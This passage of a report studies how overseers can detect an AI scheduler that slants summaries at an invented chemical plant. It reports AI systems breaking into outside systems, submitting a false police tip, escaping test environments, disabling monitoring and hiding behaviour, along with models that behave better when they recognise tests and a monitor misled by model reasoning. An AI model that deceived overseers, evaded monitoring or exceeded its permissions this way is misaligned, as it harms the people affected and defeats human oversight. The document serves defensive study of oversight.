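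The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, with under 2% of recipients clicking on a fake password reset and 31% on a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. The compulsory yearly security course made no measurable difference, since people who had just taken it failed about as often as those who were overdue.

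One likely reason is that people hardly looked at the training, as more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who didn't finish, although people who finish may be more careful to begin with.

An earlier trial had a worse result. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half of them saw a training page, which they could read or ignore, after a dangerous action such as entering a password. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half. A false sense of security may explain the difference. In a later questionnaire, which only 151 people completed, 43% of those who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe.

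In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied how people behave after failing a phishing test, using records of 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large university. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but clicking and then being shown a training page seems to have raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This effect largely disappeared when the page explained the emotional trick or urged people to report suspicious emails.

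Reminders may provide most of the benefit of training. Ho and colleagues describe a follow-up experiment, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), in which training helped slightly, but staff who received only emails warning of the consequences of failure did just as well.

The plant should therefore expect at most a modest benefit from teaching its supervisor to recognise slanted summaries. She can ask for the test sheets, but the usual lessons about odd addresses and unexpected links would not help her, because the scheduler's messages come from the right address at the expected time. If the plant trains its overseers, it needs an untrained group for comparison, or it may credit the training for better results that came from easier planted errors.

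### Lures written by AI

Language models have made personalized phishing emails cheap. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 staff at a German university. For 3,310 of them, AI models read up to five web pages about the person, wrote a profile and composed a personal email, at a cost of about three cents each. 10.0% of these recipients clicked, compared with about 4% for generic emails. The university had told everyone shortly beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming.

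The advantage of personalised emails may be smaller than those figures suggest. Only people with information about them online could receive one, and when the researchers sent generic emails to similar people, 3.3% to 7.6% clicked, depending on the subgroup. A human researcher who spent seven minutes on each email did much better than the models, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails. But Czybik and colleagues deliberately used modest models that anyone can download. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports a smaller trial, with 101 participants, in which human experts' emails and fully automated ones both had a click rate of 54%.

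BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the Berlin institute where some of the team work, recommends assuming that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and limiting the damage when it does. The plant's hazard log follows the same approach, based on the assumption that the scheduler will try to mislead the supervisor every time.

### Colleagues who raise the alarm

Staff are more useful for detecting attacks as a group than for blocking them individually. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and in the last five months their reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Software sorted most of the reports, and the company's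 IT staff handled the remaining 1.5 or so a day.

One report can protect everyone else, even if most people miss the email. Employees in that trial reported about 9% of the simulated emails. Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* (2026) gives a similar figure, one in ten, for 13.9 million simulated emails. If 100 people receive an email and each has a one in ten chance of reporting it, at least one report is almost certain. At the same rate, the chance that any of the plant's five overseers reports a slanted summary is only 41%, even if they judge it independently. An overseer who already believes the summary is especially unlikely to report it. Among Lain and colleagues' untrained participants, only 6% of those who took a dangerous action then reported the email. Several plants that use the same scheduler could partly make up for their small numbers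 of overseers by pooling their reports.

A short warning at the top of suspicious emails also reduced dangerous actions, from 2,994 to 998. A longer warning that listed reasons was not significantly better. The company put these warnings only on its simulated emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. At the plant, a program could count the failures on the original sheets and show the supervisor a one-line warning only when the summary gives a different number, since a warning on every summary would soon lose its effect.

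### Measures that work on someone who believes the lie

Suppose a fraudster posing as the managing director emails an accounts clerk and asks her to pay £80,000 to a new supplier today. She believes the email, so vigilance has failed, but procedures can still stop the payment.

The company may require her to confirm the request through a *separate channel*, for example by calling the director on the number in the company directory. The fraudster controls the email but not the director's phone. The call would be useless if she took the number from the email.

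If the email instead leads her to a fake copy of the bank's website, *phishing-resistant login* can protect her. A password manager does not offer her password there, because the web address differs from the one it has stored. A hardware security key gives more protection, because its response works only on the genuine site and she has no code to give away. Ho and colleagues suggest that such tools may be a better use of money than training, although they did not test the tools and acknowledge that these can be awkward to use.

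A payment limit caps what the company can lose through one deceived clerk. A waiting period before the first payment to a new supplier gives someone time to notice the fraud. It also removes the benefit of urgency. John Wilson, a researcher at the security company Fortra, told Help Net Security that urgency is one of the techniques that have stayed the same while the technology changed. Fixed criteria, such as paying only invoices that match a purchase order, make the email's story irrelevant.

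Each of these has a version for the plant, with weaknesses of its own.

| Measure | At the plant | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channel | The supervisor calls the contractor, on the number in the site directory, to ask when he is free and what he found last time | He knows his bookings only from the scheduler |
| Phishing-resistant login | The approval form takes test results directly from the contractor's store and has no field for figures from the summary | Someone gives the scheduler permission to edit the store |
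| Payment limit | At most four of the 400 valves may have a postponed test at once, and never two that protect the same vessel | One bad delay may be enough to burst a vessel |
| Waiting period | A delay takes effect after seven days, and the contractor's original booking stands until then | Nobody looks at the decision during the week |
| Fixed criteria | No delay if the original sheets show more than two failures in the last 50 tests of that valve type | The scheduler decides which valves count as one type |

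The plant can add a physical check. A technician clamps a portable rig to the valve, and the rig pulls on the stem and records the force needed to lift it. The rig stores its own readings and has no connection to the scheduler. Under the plant's rule, a delay takes effect only after the rig shows that the valve lifts within its permitted range. The supervisor can't waive this rule, whatever the scheduler argues.

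Suppose the rig finds 80% of jammed valves and the plant repairs them. If the true failure rate is 0.1 per year, about 10% of the valves have jammed by the end of the first year. The check reduces that to 2%, so the average chance of a jam during the second year is about 7% instead of 15%. The reduction is the same even if the supervisor still believes the false rate of 0.02.

The average over the two years is about 6%, still above the 5% she would accept if she knew the true rate. The fixed criterion would have ruled out this delay, because the sheets show five failures in 50 tests. The rig is more useful when the sheets are incomplete, so the plant has good reason to use both.

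### Where the comparison fails

Once a company identifies a phishing campaign, it can block the sender and delete the remaining emails without losing anything useful. The plant can't simply block the scheduler, because it bought the system for its advice and most of that advice is probably good. Staff can also learn to be wary of unexpected messages from strangers, but the scheduler sends the supervisor messages every day, so constant suspicion would be tiring and usually mistaken.

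The scheduler also knows her much better than a phisher would. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed simulated phishing emails to 180 US workers. Each added level of personal detail raised by 28% the odds that a worker would say they intended to click. Workers who did not intend to click were less likely to report a more personalized email and more likely to delete it, so a well-targeted message may also be less likely to raise an alarm.

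These were stated intentions in a survey, and more information does not always help a deceiver. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, the people with the most material about them online clicked on personal emails about half as often as the others. But a staff web page contains little about how someone makes decisions, while the scheduler may have a record of every recommendation the supervisor accepted or refused and the argument given for each.

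A separate channel is also harder to find at the plant. The fraudster in the clerk's case controls one email, but the scheduler may supply the information in the contractor's calendar, the maintenance database and the control-room screen. If all three show that a test can wait, the supervisor may still be relying on the scheduler alone.

Phishing click rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the supervisor would approve a bad delay. The procedures carry over better than the training because they do not require her to recognise anything.

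### The good advice that strict rules discard

Fixed rules block good advice as well as bad. The scheduler will sometimes be right that a valve can wait, and testing it unnecessarily adds some danger, because shutting down and restarting a reactor is hazardous.

Whether the rules are worth their cost depends heavily on how often the advice is bad. Suppose the scheduler recommends 100 delays a year and ten are unsafe. The rules block nine of the unsafe delays and 30 of the 90 safe ones. If each unnecessary test costs £2,000, the plant loses £60,000 a year.

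For a valve with the true failure rate of 0.1, a delay raises the average chance of a jam in the second year from 5% to 15%. The plant needs the valve about once in 1,000 years, so blocking the delay avoids a 1 in 10,000 chance of a burst. If a burst would cost £100 million, including the deaths, blocking one delay is worth £10,000 and blocking nine is worth £90,000. The rules save more than they cost, but not by a wide margin. If only two of the 100 recommendations were unsafe, the rules would cost more than they saved.

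The plant could reserve strict rules for equipment whose failure could kill someone, as it does with its other costly checks. Somebody would still have to decide which valves the rules cover, and a slanted summary could influence that decision too.

Another option is to let argument alone be enough for the scheduler to get a test brought forward, but never to get one postponed. Bad advice would then usually waste money without endangering anyone. The contractor's hours are limited, however, so a run of early tests on sound valves could leave no time for a valve that needs testing.

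Defenders of fixed rules can also reply that good advice should change the rule instead of the individual decision. If the scheduler finds that a new type of seal makes valves jam less often, engineers can test the claim on a sample of valves and revise the criterion at the next quarterly review. Until then, the plant pays for tests it may not need. A manipulative scheduler would also gain more by influencing the review than a single decision, because a bad criterion affects every valve of that type. The engineers should therefore base the change on their own measurements and leave the scheduler's argument out of the file.

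Emergencies are the hardest case, because a rule without exceptions could shut the reactor down. The plant could have a manager outside production grant exceptions, limit each one to 30 days, and require evidence that does not come from the scheduler. But each exception that ends well makes the next one easier to grant. If the manager grants 20 a year, the plant is again relying on one person's judgement, and the scheduler only has to convince that person.

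## Why reporting misses manipulation that nobody notices

Whether strict rules are worthwhile at the invented chemical plant depends on how often the scheduler gives bad advice. The plant's managers would probably start by counting staff reports. But a supervisor can't report a misleading summary if she doesn't notice that it is misleading, so her reports will mostly describe failed attempts to mislead her.

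### How near-miss reporting works

Aviation's best-known system for collecting *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not, grew out of a crash. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early because they misunderstood their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

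The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to pass on safety warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it but NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to their regulator. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened. NASA's analysts read the report, call the reporter if something is unclear, remove identifying details and add the report to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

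An event gets reported only if somebody notices it, recognises it as reportable and is willing to report it. ASRS makes people much more willing to report, but does much less to help them notice events. People in aviation often notice anyway, because an alarm sounds or another aircraft appears in the windscreen. A supervisor who signs a slanted summary gets no comparable warning.

Suppose the scheduler slants 100 summaries. The supervisor finds something wrong with 20 and refuses those delays, but she attributes 12 to clerical error and reports the other eight. The log then contains only delays that she stopped. A manager who reads it could conclude that the scheduler seldom misleads anyone and that the supervisor always catches it when it does, although 80 unsafe delays went through.

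NASA warns users of its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) not to estimate how often something happens from the number of reports, because people choose whether to send them. A rise in reports may mean more danger or more willingness to report.

AI developers and governments are still building their own systems. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates information sharing, an ongoing exchange for learning and prevention, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body. An AI version of ASRS would mostly do information sharing and laws such as California's require incident reporting, but neither can start until somebody knows that something has happened.

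### How much harm hospital staff report

Medical researchers have measured the gap between the harm that happens to patients and the harm that staff report, using patients' charts as a second source. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, Classen and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three American hospitals. In the most thorough method, reviewers searched each chart for clues, such as an order for an antidote, and a doctor confirmed whether the patient had been harmed.

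That method found 354 events. An automated search of the hospitals' billing codes found 35, and the voluntary reporting systems contained four. Staff had therefore reported about 1% of the harm that the three methods found between them.

The Inspector General of the US health department found a smaller gap in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Reviewers had identified harm to Medicare patients from their charts. The Inspector General then asked the hospitals which of these events were in their reporting systems, and about 14% were. Staff had not seen 62% of the events as reportable, and another 25% were of a kind they usually reported but had not reported this time (figures are rounded). Fear of blame may explain some of that 25%, but a promise of immunity would do little about the much larger group that staff had not seen as reportable.

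Some of that silence was reasonable. Both reviews counted harm that nobody could have prevented, and a nurse may not think a known side effect of a necessary drug belongs in an incident report. But harm to a patient usually leaves a trace, such as a fever or a second operation, and the people who write the charts are mostly trying to describe it. A slanted summary leaves an approval with good reasons on file, and the valve may not be used for years. The plant's staff would therefore probably report a smaller share of cases than the hospital figures suggest.

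### How long recent AI incidents stayed undiscovered

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests that the company believed were sealed off from the internet. The earliest intrusions dated from April. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found all three incidents the next day. The evidence had been in its files for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

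That review missed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the intrusion in August while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR.

A smaller incident took 72 days to discover. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, posing as someone who might have information. Anthropic found out on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The tip had gone to spam and never reached the detectives. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* explains that the model was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web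 pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data but not submitting forms. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the tip was one of several unintended actions on outside systems that Anthropic discovered in late September and described as having minimal real-world impact.

TechRadar's article on the US guidance for AI incidents sets those 72 days beside the 84 days that OpenAI took to notify Australia of a breach. But the 72 days run from the event to its discovery, while the 84 run from the event to notification of the victim. Measured from event to notification, the police tip took 81 days.

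It is harder to tell when OpenAI noticed the problem with its agents. OpenAI says that during training runs in May and June, its agents found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet despite restrictions. Some left messages for each other on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site, and outside researchers infer that OpenAI's staff learned of it then. If they are right, OpenAI noticed the problem early but was unwilling to tell the public.

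The formal outside review could not answer the question because OpenAI chose which dates it covered. According to METR (2026), the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR's staff read were from 7 July or later.

| Incident | Time until discovery | Found by | Did it involve an overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | About seven months | Anthropic | No evidence of it |
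| Three other Claude intrusions | Up to about three months | Anthropic | No evidence of it |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | Anthropic | No, the police do not oversee the model |
| OpenAI's agents communicate and escape their test environments | Unclear | Wiki moderators, outside researchers and OpenAI | In part |
| Invented reviewer in the UK exercise | Three days | AI Security Institute | Yes, the maintainer of an outside project |
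| OpenAI's agents disable monitoring | 17 days at most | OpenAI | Yes, the staff who relied on the monitor |

The "in part" entry is based on OpenAI's own finding that some agents tried to conceal their behaviour, as reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in its four intrusions. Most of the long delays therefore show how slowly companies notice unauthorised actions, but give little direct evidence about the deception of overseers.

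The clearest cases of misled overseers came to light fastest, but this does not show that overseers generally discover deceptions quickly. Suppose half of all deceptions come to light within two weeks and the other half after more than a year. For the first year, every known case will have been found within two weeks. A deception from July 2026 that takes a year to find cannot be in the table yet.

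### Seeded tests

Airport security has the same problem, since a screener who misses a gun does not know she missed it. Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software shows a message that the image was false. The airport can then measure what share of these images its staff notice, without relying on real weapons.

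*Seeded tests*, like the deliberate errors the plant used to rate its barriers, can also measure reporting. Suppose a company owns 20 plants like the invented one. Each receives ten recommendations a week, and none yet requires its supervisors to read the original test sheets. Over a year, the scheduler writes about 10,400 summaries, and a separate program then removes failed tests from 200 of them. If a supervisor approves a delay based on an altered summary, the approval form blocks the delay. Once she has decided, the screen shows the full record and a notice that the summary was altered as a test.

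If staff report 30 of the 200 seeds, their reporting rate is 15%. If they also report six real cases in the same year, those six are probably about 15% of the total, which suggests about 40 real cases (6 ÷ 0.15). Because six is a small count, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 15 to 87, and even 15 is more than twice the number in the log.

The seeds can also show whether supervisors are failing to notice manipulation or failing to report it. If they refuse 80 seeded delays but report only 30, they notice far more than they report, and a simpler reporting form might help. If they approve 170, a simpler form won't help, because they aren't noticing the manipulation.

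The supplier must keep the seeds out of the scheduler's training data. Otherwise a seed that fooled a supervisor would count as an approval, and training would reward the omission the company planted.

How often the seeds appear affects the result. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A company that seeds heavily for a month and then stops will have measured more vigilance than it normally gets.

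The estimate of 40 also assumes that real manipulation is as easy to notice as the seeds. Seeds can copy known cases, such as the altered records and mislabelled transcripts in Anthropic's case studies, but not methods that nobody has thought of. Tests of AI models have the same limitation. Before its intrusions, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and it expects other gaps remain. If the company's plants had another 60 events so subtle that no supervisor reported them, the true total would be 100, but the seeded test would still give 40.

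### Comparing two searches

*Capture-recapture*, the method from ecology that two hazard-analysis teams could use on their lists, can also be applied to events, and it does not need seeds. Suppose that over three years the company's staff report 20 misleading summaries, and auditors who look through the approval files for anything odd find 30, including six that staff also reported.

Staff found 6 of the auditors' 30 events, or 20%, so they probably found about 20% of all events. Staff found 20 events overall, which puts the estimated total at 20 ÷ 0.2, or 100. Together the two groups found 44 different events, leaving an estimated 56 that neither group found.

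This estimate is sensitive to the number of matches. If one of the six is a mistake because the two records describe different summaries for the same valve, the estimate rises to 120. The company therefore needs event records detailed enough to show whether two people found the same summary. If all six matches are correct, a standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate to 92, with a 95% range of roughly 46 to 138.

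The two searches are also unlikely to be independent. Both groups will tend to notice the same clumsy omissions, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. If auditors avoid approvals that staff have already questioned, the estimate will be too large. If there were another 60 events that neither group could notice, the true total would be 160, but the estimate would still be 100.

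After finding the fourth intrusion, Anthropic ran a second search, checking about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found the same four intrusions and nothing else as severe. Capture-recapture would therefore estimate a total of 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4 intrusions, with none left undetected. That is reassuring about intrusions that resemble the four. But the searches were far from independent, since both looked for internet access and the staff who designed the second already knew what they had missed. Neither search would detect a model that misled its reviewers without going online.

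The search for OpenAI's agents may offer a better chance to estimate how much goes unnoticed. *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six independent investigations found more than ten websites that OpenAI had not disclosed. One group, the Nightingale collective, made the discoveries described in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). If every group published its full list of sites and its search methods, the overlap between lists would give a rough idea of how many sites nobody has found. Groups that started from one another's leads would have to be counted together.

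### Deciding again from the raw evidence

Both of those estimates depend on somebody noticing something odd. The company can avoid this dependence by choosing past approvals at random and giving another supervisor the original test sheets without the scheduler's summary. She needs enough time to read them and must not know what her colleague decided.

Suppose she and others decide 1,000 of the year's approvals again and reach a different decision on 40. Supervisors sometimes disagree about the same facts, so an engineer checks each of the 40 summaries against the sheets and finds that 12 left out something material. That is 1.2% of the sample, which implies about 125 of the year's 10,400 recommendations, with a 95% range of roughly 65 to 220.

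The seeded test suggested 40 events a year, and capture-recapture suggested about 33. Their agreement would have looked like confirmation, but both estimates leave out events that supervisors and auditors overlook. If the figure of 125 is right, staff report only about 5% of real events instead of 15%, and the seeded events were too easy to notice. Checking 1,000 decisions at half an hour each takes 500 hours, so the company might sample approvals for dangerous equipment more heavily and weight the results.

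Anthropic's investigation of its intrusions shows how much an assessment can change when it excludes the system's own account. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the incident on its own, they were much more likely to read it as evidence of a real system than Mythos 5 had been at the time.

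Anthropic also tested an AI monitor that reviews transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The monitor is a program, but a tired human overseer reading the same explanations could easily make the same mistake.

Removing the model's explanation does not always help. In another of the intrusions, the actions alone did not look harmful, and the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had noticed the harm it was doing and said so. A reviewer should therefore read the explanation too, but only after reaching a provisional decision without it, as the supervisor would.

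Re-decision still misses failures that never reached the test sheets, such as one that a contractor mentioned only in an email. If that happens in another 1% of approvals, the true rate is 2.2%, but the sample still gives 1.2%. Only a physical test of the valve would reveal the difference, and only if the valve is still jammed.

### When nobody has found anything

Many plants will have no reports at all. The limit of about 3/*n* for clean checks applies only if each check would find a misleading summary, so an estimate based on no reports must allow for manipulation that staff miss or don't report. Let *r* be the share of interactions that are manipulative, *d* the chance that staff report a manipulative interaction, and *n* the number of interactions. If events are independent, the chance of no reports is (1 − *rd*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*nrd*). This falls to 5% when *nrd* is about 3, so if there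 are no reports, *r* is below about 3/(*nd*) with 95% confidence.

One plant has about 520 recommendations a year. If its staff reported every misleading summary, a year without reports would put the rate of misleading summaries below 0.6%, or three events. If staff report only 15% of them (*d* = 15%), the limit rises to 3.8%, or 20 events. If they report only 5%, it is 11.5%, or 60 events. A longer record without reports lowers the limit on the rate, but up to 3/*d* events could still have gone unreported, however long the record is.

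In this formula, *d* is an average over all the real events, including the subtlest. If half of them are as easy to notice as the seeds and the rest are impossible to notice, *d* falls from 15% to 7.5% and the limit doubles. If every real event is impossible to notice, *d* is zero and there is no limit.

A company can have a *d* of zero for part of its operations without realising it. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report while there was a gap in its safeguards on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of that period's risk from very low to low and said similar unknown problems were now more likely. The gap involved no deception, but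 Anthropic's inference was sound and would apply equally to a manipulation discovered late.

Outsiders usually cannot work out even what share of incidents a company discloses. A letter to OpenAI published by Rep. Casar's office lists questions the company had not answered, including how many times in the past year a model in internal use had exceeded its authority and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed. There is also no standard way to collect such figures. After three workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI systems in use, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

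### Testing staff by deceiving them

Seeded tests deceive honest people at work. The US professional code for psychologists permits deception in research only if the study is valuable enough to justify it, no method without deception would work, and the deception is not reasonably expected to cause severe distress. Researchers must also explain the deception to participants as soon as they can. By that standard, the company should estimate how often summaries mislead by using re-decision, which deceives nobody, and use seeded tests only to find out whether supervisors notice misleading summaries.

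Consent matters even when a test does no physical harm. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021), Wu and Lu, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, described testing whether volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system would notice flawed code disguised as repairs. This was a good question, as an AI agent's later attack on an open-source maintainer shows, but the researchers had not asked the project's leaders for permission, and the maintainers had not agreed to be research subjects. A senior maintainer banned the whole university from contributing, volunteers had to recheck hundreds of its earlier contributions, and the researchers apologised and withdrew the paper.

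The company can ask for general consent without revealing the dates. Supervisors and their representatives could agree in advance to the number of seeds, the kinds of omission allowed and who sees the results. Some seeds should be off limits even if they would work, such as a false message that a colleague has been hurt. A real manipulator might use the same tactics, so the company would have to accept that it cannot measure how its staff would respond to them.

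Managers will be tempted to use individual scores in pay reviews. Supervisors would then probably refuse more delays, good and bad, hide their mistakes, and lose the willingness to report, which ASRS works hard to protect. Results for a whole plant are enough to estimate *d*. Individual results are needed only to find a supervisor who approves nearly every seed, so that somebody can help her before she signs anything dangerous.

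Seeds can also make a real event look like a test. A supervisor who finds four failures missing may assume that it is another test and wait for a message on the screen to confirm it. The company should tell her to treat every discrepancy as real. If no message identifies it as a test after she decides, the safety engineer should recheck the valve that day.

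## When the system can mislead its certifiers

Certification relies on an AI system behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary work, but the system may be able to tell the two apart. Suppose the outside assessor at the invented chemical plant has the scheduler summarise 100 old valve records, finds every summary accurate and renews the certificate. He is predicting that the supervisor will get equally accurate summaries next year. The test doesn't support that prediction if the scheduler behaves differently when it recognises a test. Testing a relief valve doesn't have this problem, because the valve opens at the same pressure on a test bench as on a reactor.

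Suppose the scheduler slants 10% of its summaries in ordinary work and none when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the assessor's tests, he will find 5% of the summaries slanted. If a new version recognises 95% of them, he will find only 0.5%. The new version will look ten times as honest in testing, even though it still slants 10% of the summaries the supervisor gets in ordinary work.

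### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen defeated certification in this way for seven model years. Regulators certified a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory through a set pattern of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that Volkswagen's software could detect this test from the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during the test, and from the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

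Volkswagen's software turned the emissions controls fully on only when it detected a test. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The California Air Resources Board's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covers diesel models from 2009 to 2015.

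Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the software. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, instead measured emissions from cars on the road. Their 2014 analysis raised the first doubts, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The regulators refused to certify the 2016 diesels without an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests. The EPA then told all manufacturers that it would look for such software and would no longer rely only on laboratory tests, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015).

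People at Volkswagen designed the switch, and the software had no aims of its own. An engineer who helped them pleaded guilty in 2016. US law fits such a case because, according to EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*, it bans any device that "intentionally circumvents" the emission standards.

Training can make an AI model behave better in tests without anyone programming it to, so investigators may find no person or line of code responsible. The model can also recognise a test from anything in the text it receives, such as an old date or a colleague who never replies, whereas the car relied on a handful of sensors. A rule for certifying AI should therefore cover systems that behave differently under test, whatever the cause.

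### Evidence that models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* means a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for remarks such as "this is likely a test" in the reasoning that the model writes before acting. Counting these remarks can miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

The 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI shows that recognizing a test can change what a model does. Training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. The training also made models mention tests more explicitly, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they added such signs.

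Some of the improvement may therefore be good behaviour in tests only. For test recognition to explain the whole drop in covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4%, the trained model would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests that the original model did not. This assumes that o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test, and that training changed only how often it recognised one. An increase that large is possible, but it seems more likely that the training also made the model more honest.

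That honesty may not last. The researchers gave one model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Later training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back. When they trained a different model for safety and then for performance alone, its deceptive actions increased again. A certificate based on tests run after the safety training would have been out of date by the end of the performance training.

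Newer models seem to recognise more tests. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the system card (a safety document) that OpenAI published for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The startup Gray Swan tested models for reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% over 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

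A certifier could reasonably conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra does far better than Gemini on these tests. The 0.8% cheating rate is much harder to use as a prediction of how the model will behave outside them. If the model recognised 90% of the scenarios as tests and never cheated in those, its cheating rate in the others would be 8%. Nobody has established that this happened, but assuming that it recognised none of them would also be a guess.

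Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models with high rates of *metagaming*, which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found "somewhat surprising". What a model thinks the test is for may partly explain this. For example, a model might ignore a warning in a test because it thinks the warning is part of a puzzle, but obey the same warning in real use.

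Certifiers therefore can't correct test scores by a fixed amount, because they don't know which way the scores are wrong. The scores still have some value, since models that did better in OpenAI's tests also tended to do better in real use. In September 2026 the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because internal tests showed it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Certifiers have good reason to withhold a certificate after a bad result, but much less reason to grant one after a good result if the model may have recognised the test.

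### What a safety case can rest on

The evidence in a safety case has to apply where people will use the system, not only in the laboratory. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI. It hoped for a limit on the probability of catastrophe but thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for frontier AI with established practice in safety-critical industries.

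In September 2026 OpenAI went further and proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover training but not the use of the finished model, so they would not by themselves support a certificate for the plant's scheduler.

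The measures in the guidelines produce evidence of very different strength. The table sorts the main claims by how much influence the model has over the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | The model's influence | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not plan to evade oversight | Its written reasoning | High: these are its own statements | It acts on a plan that it never wrote down |
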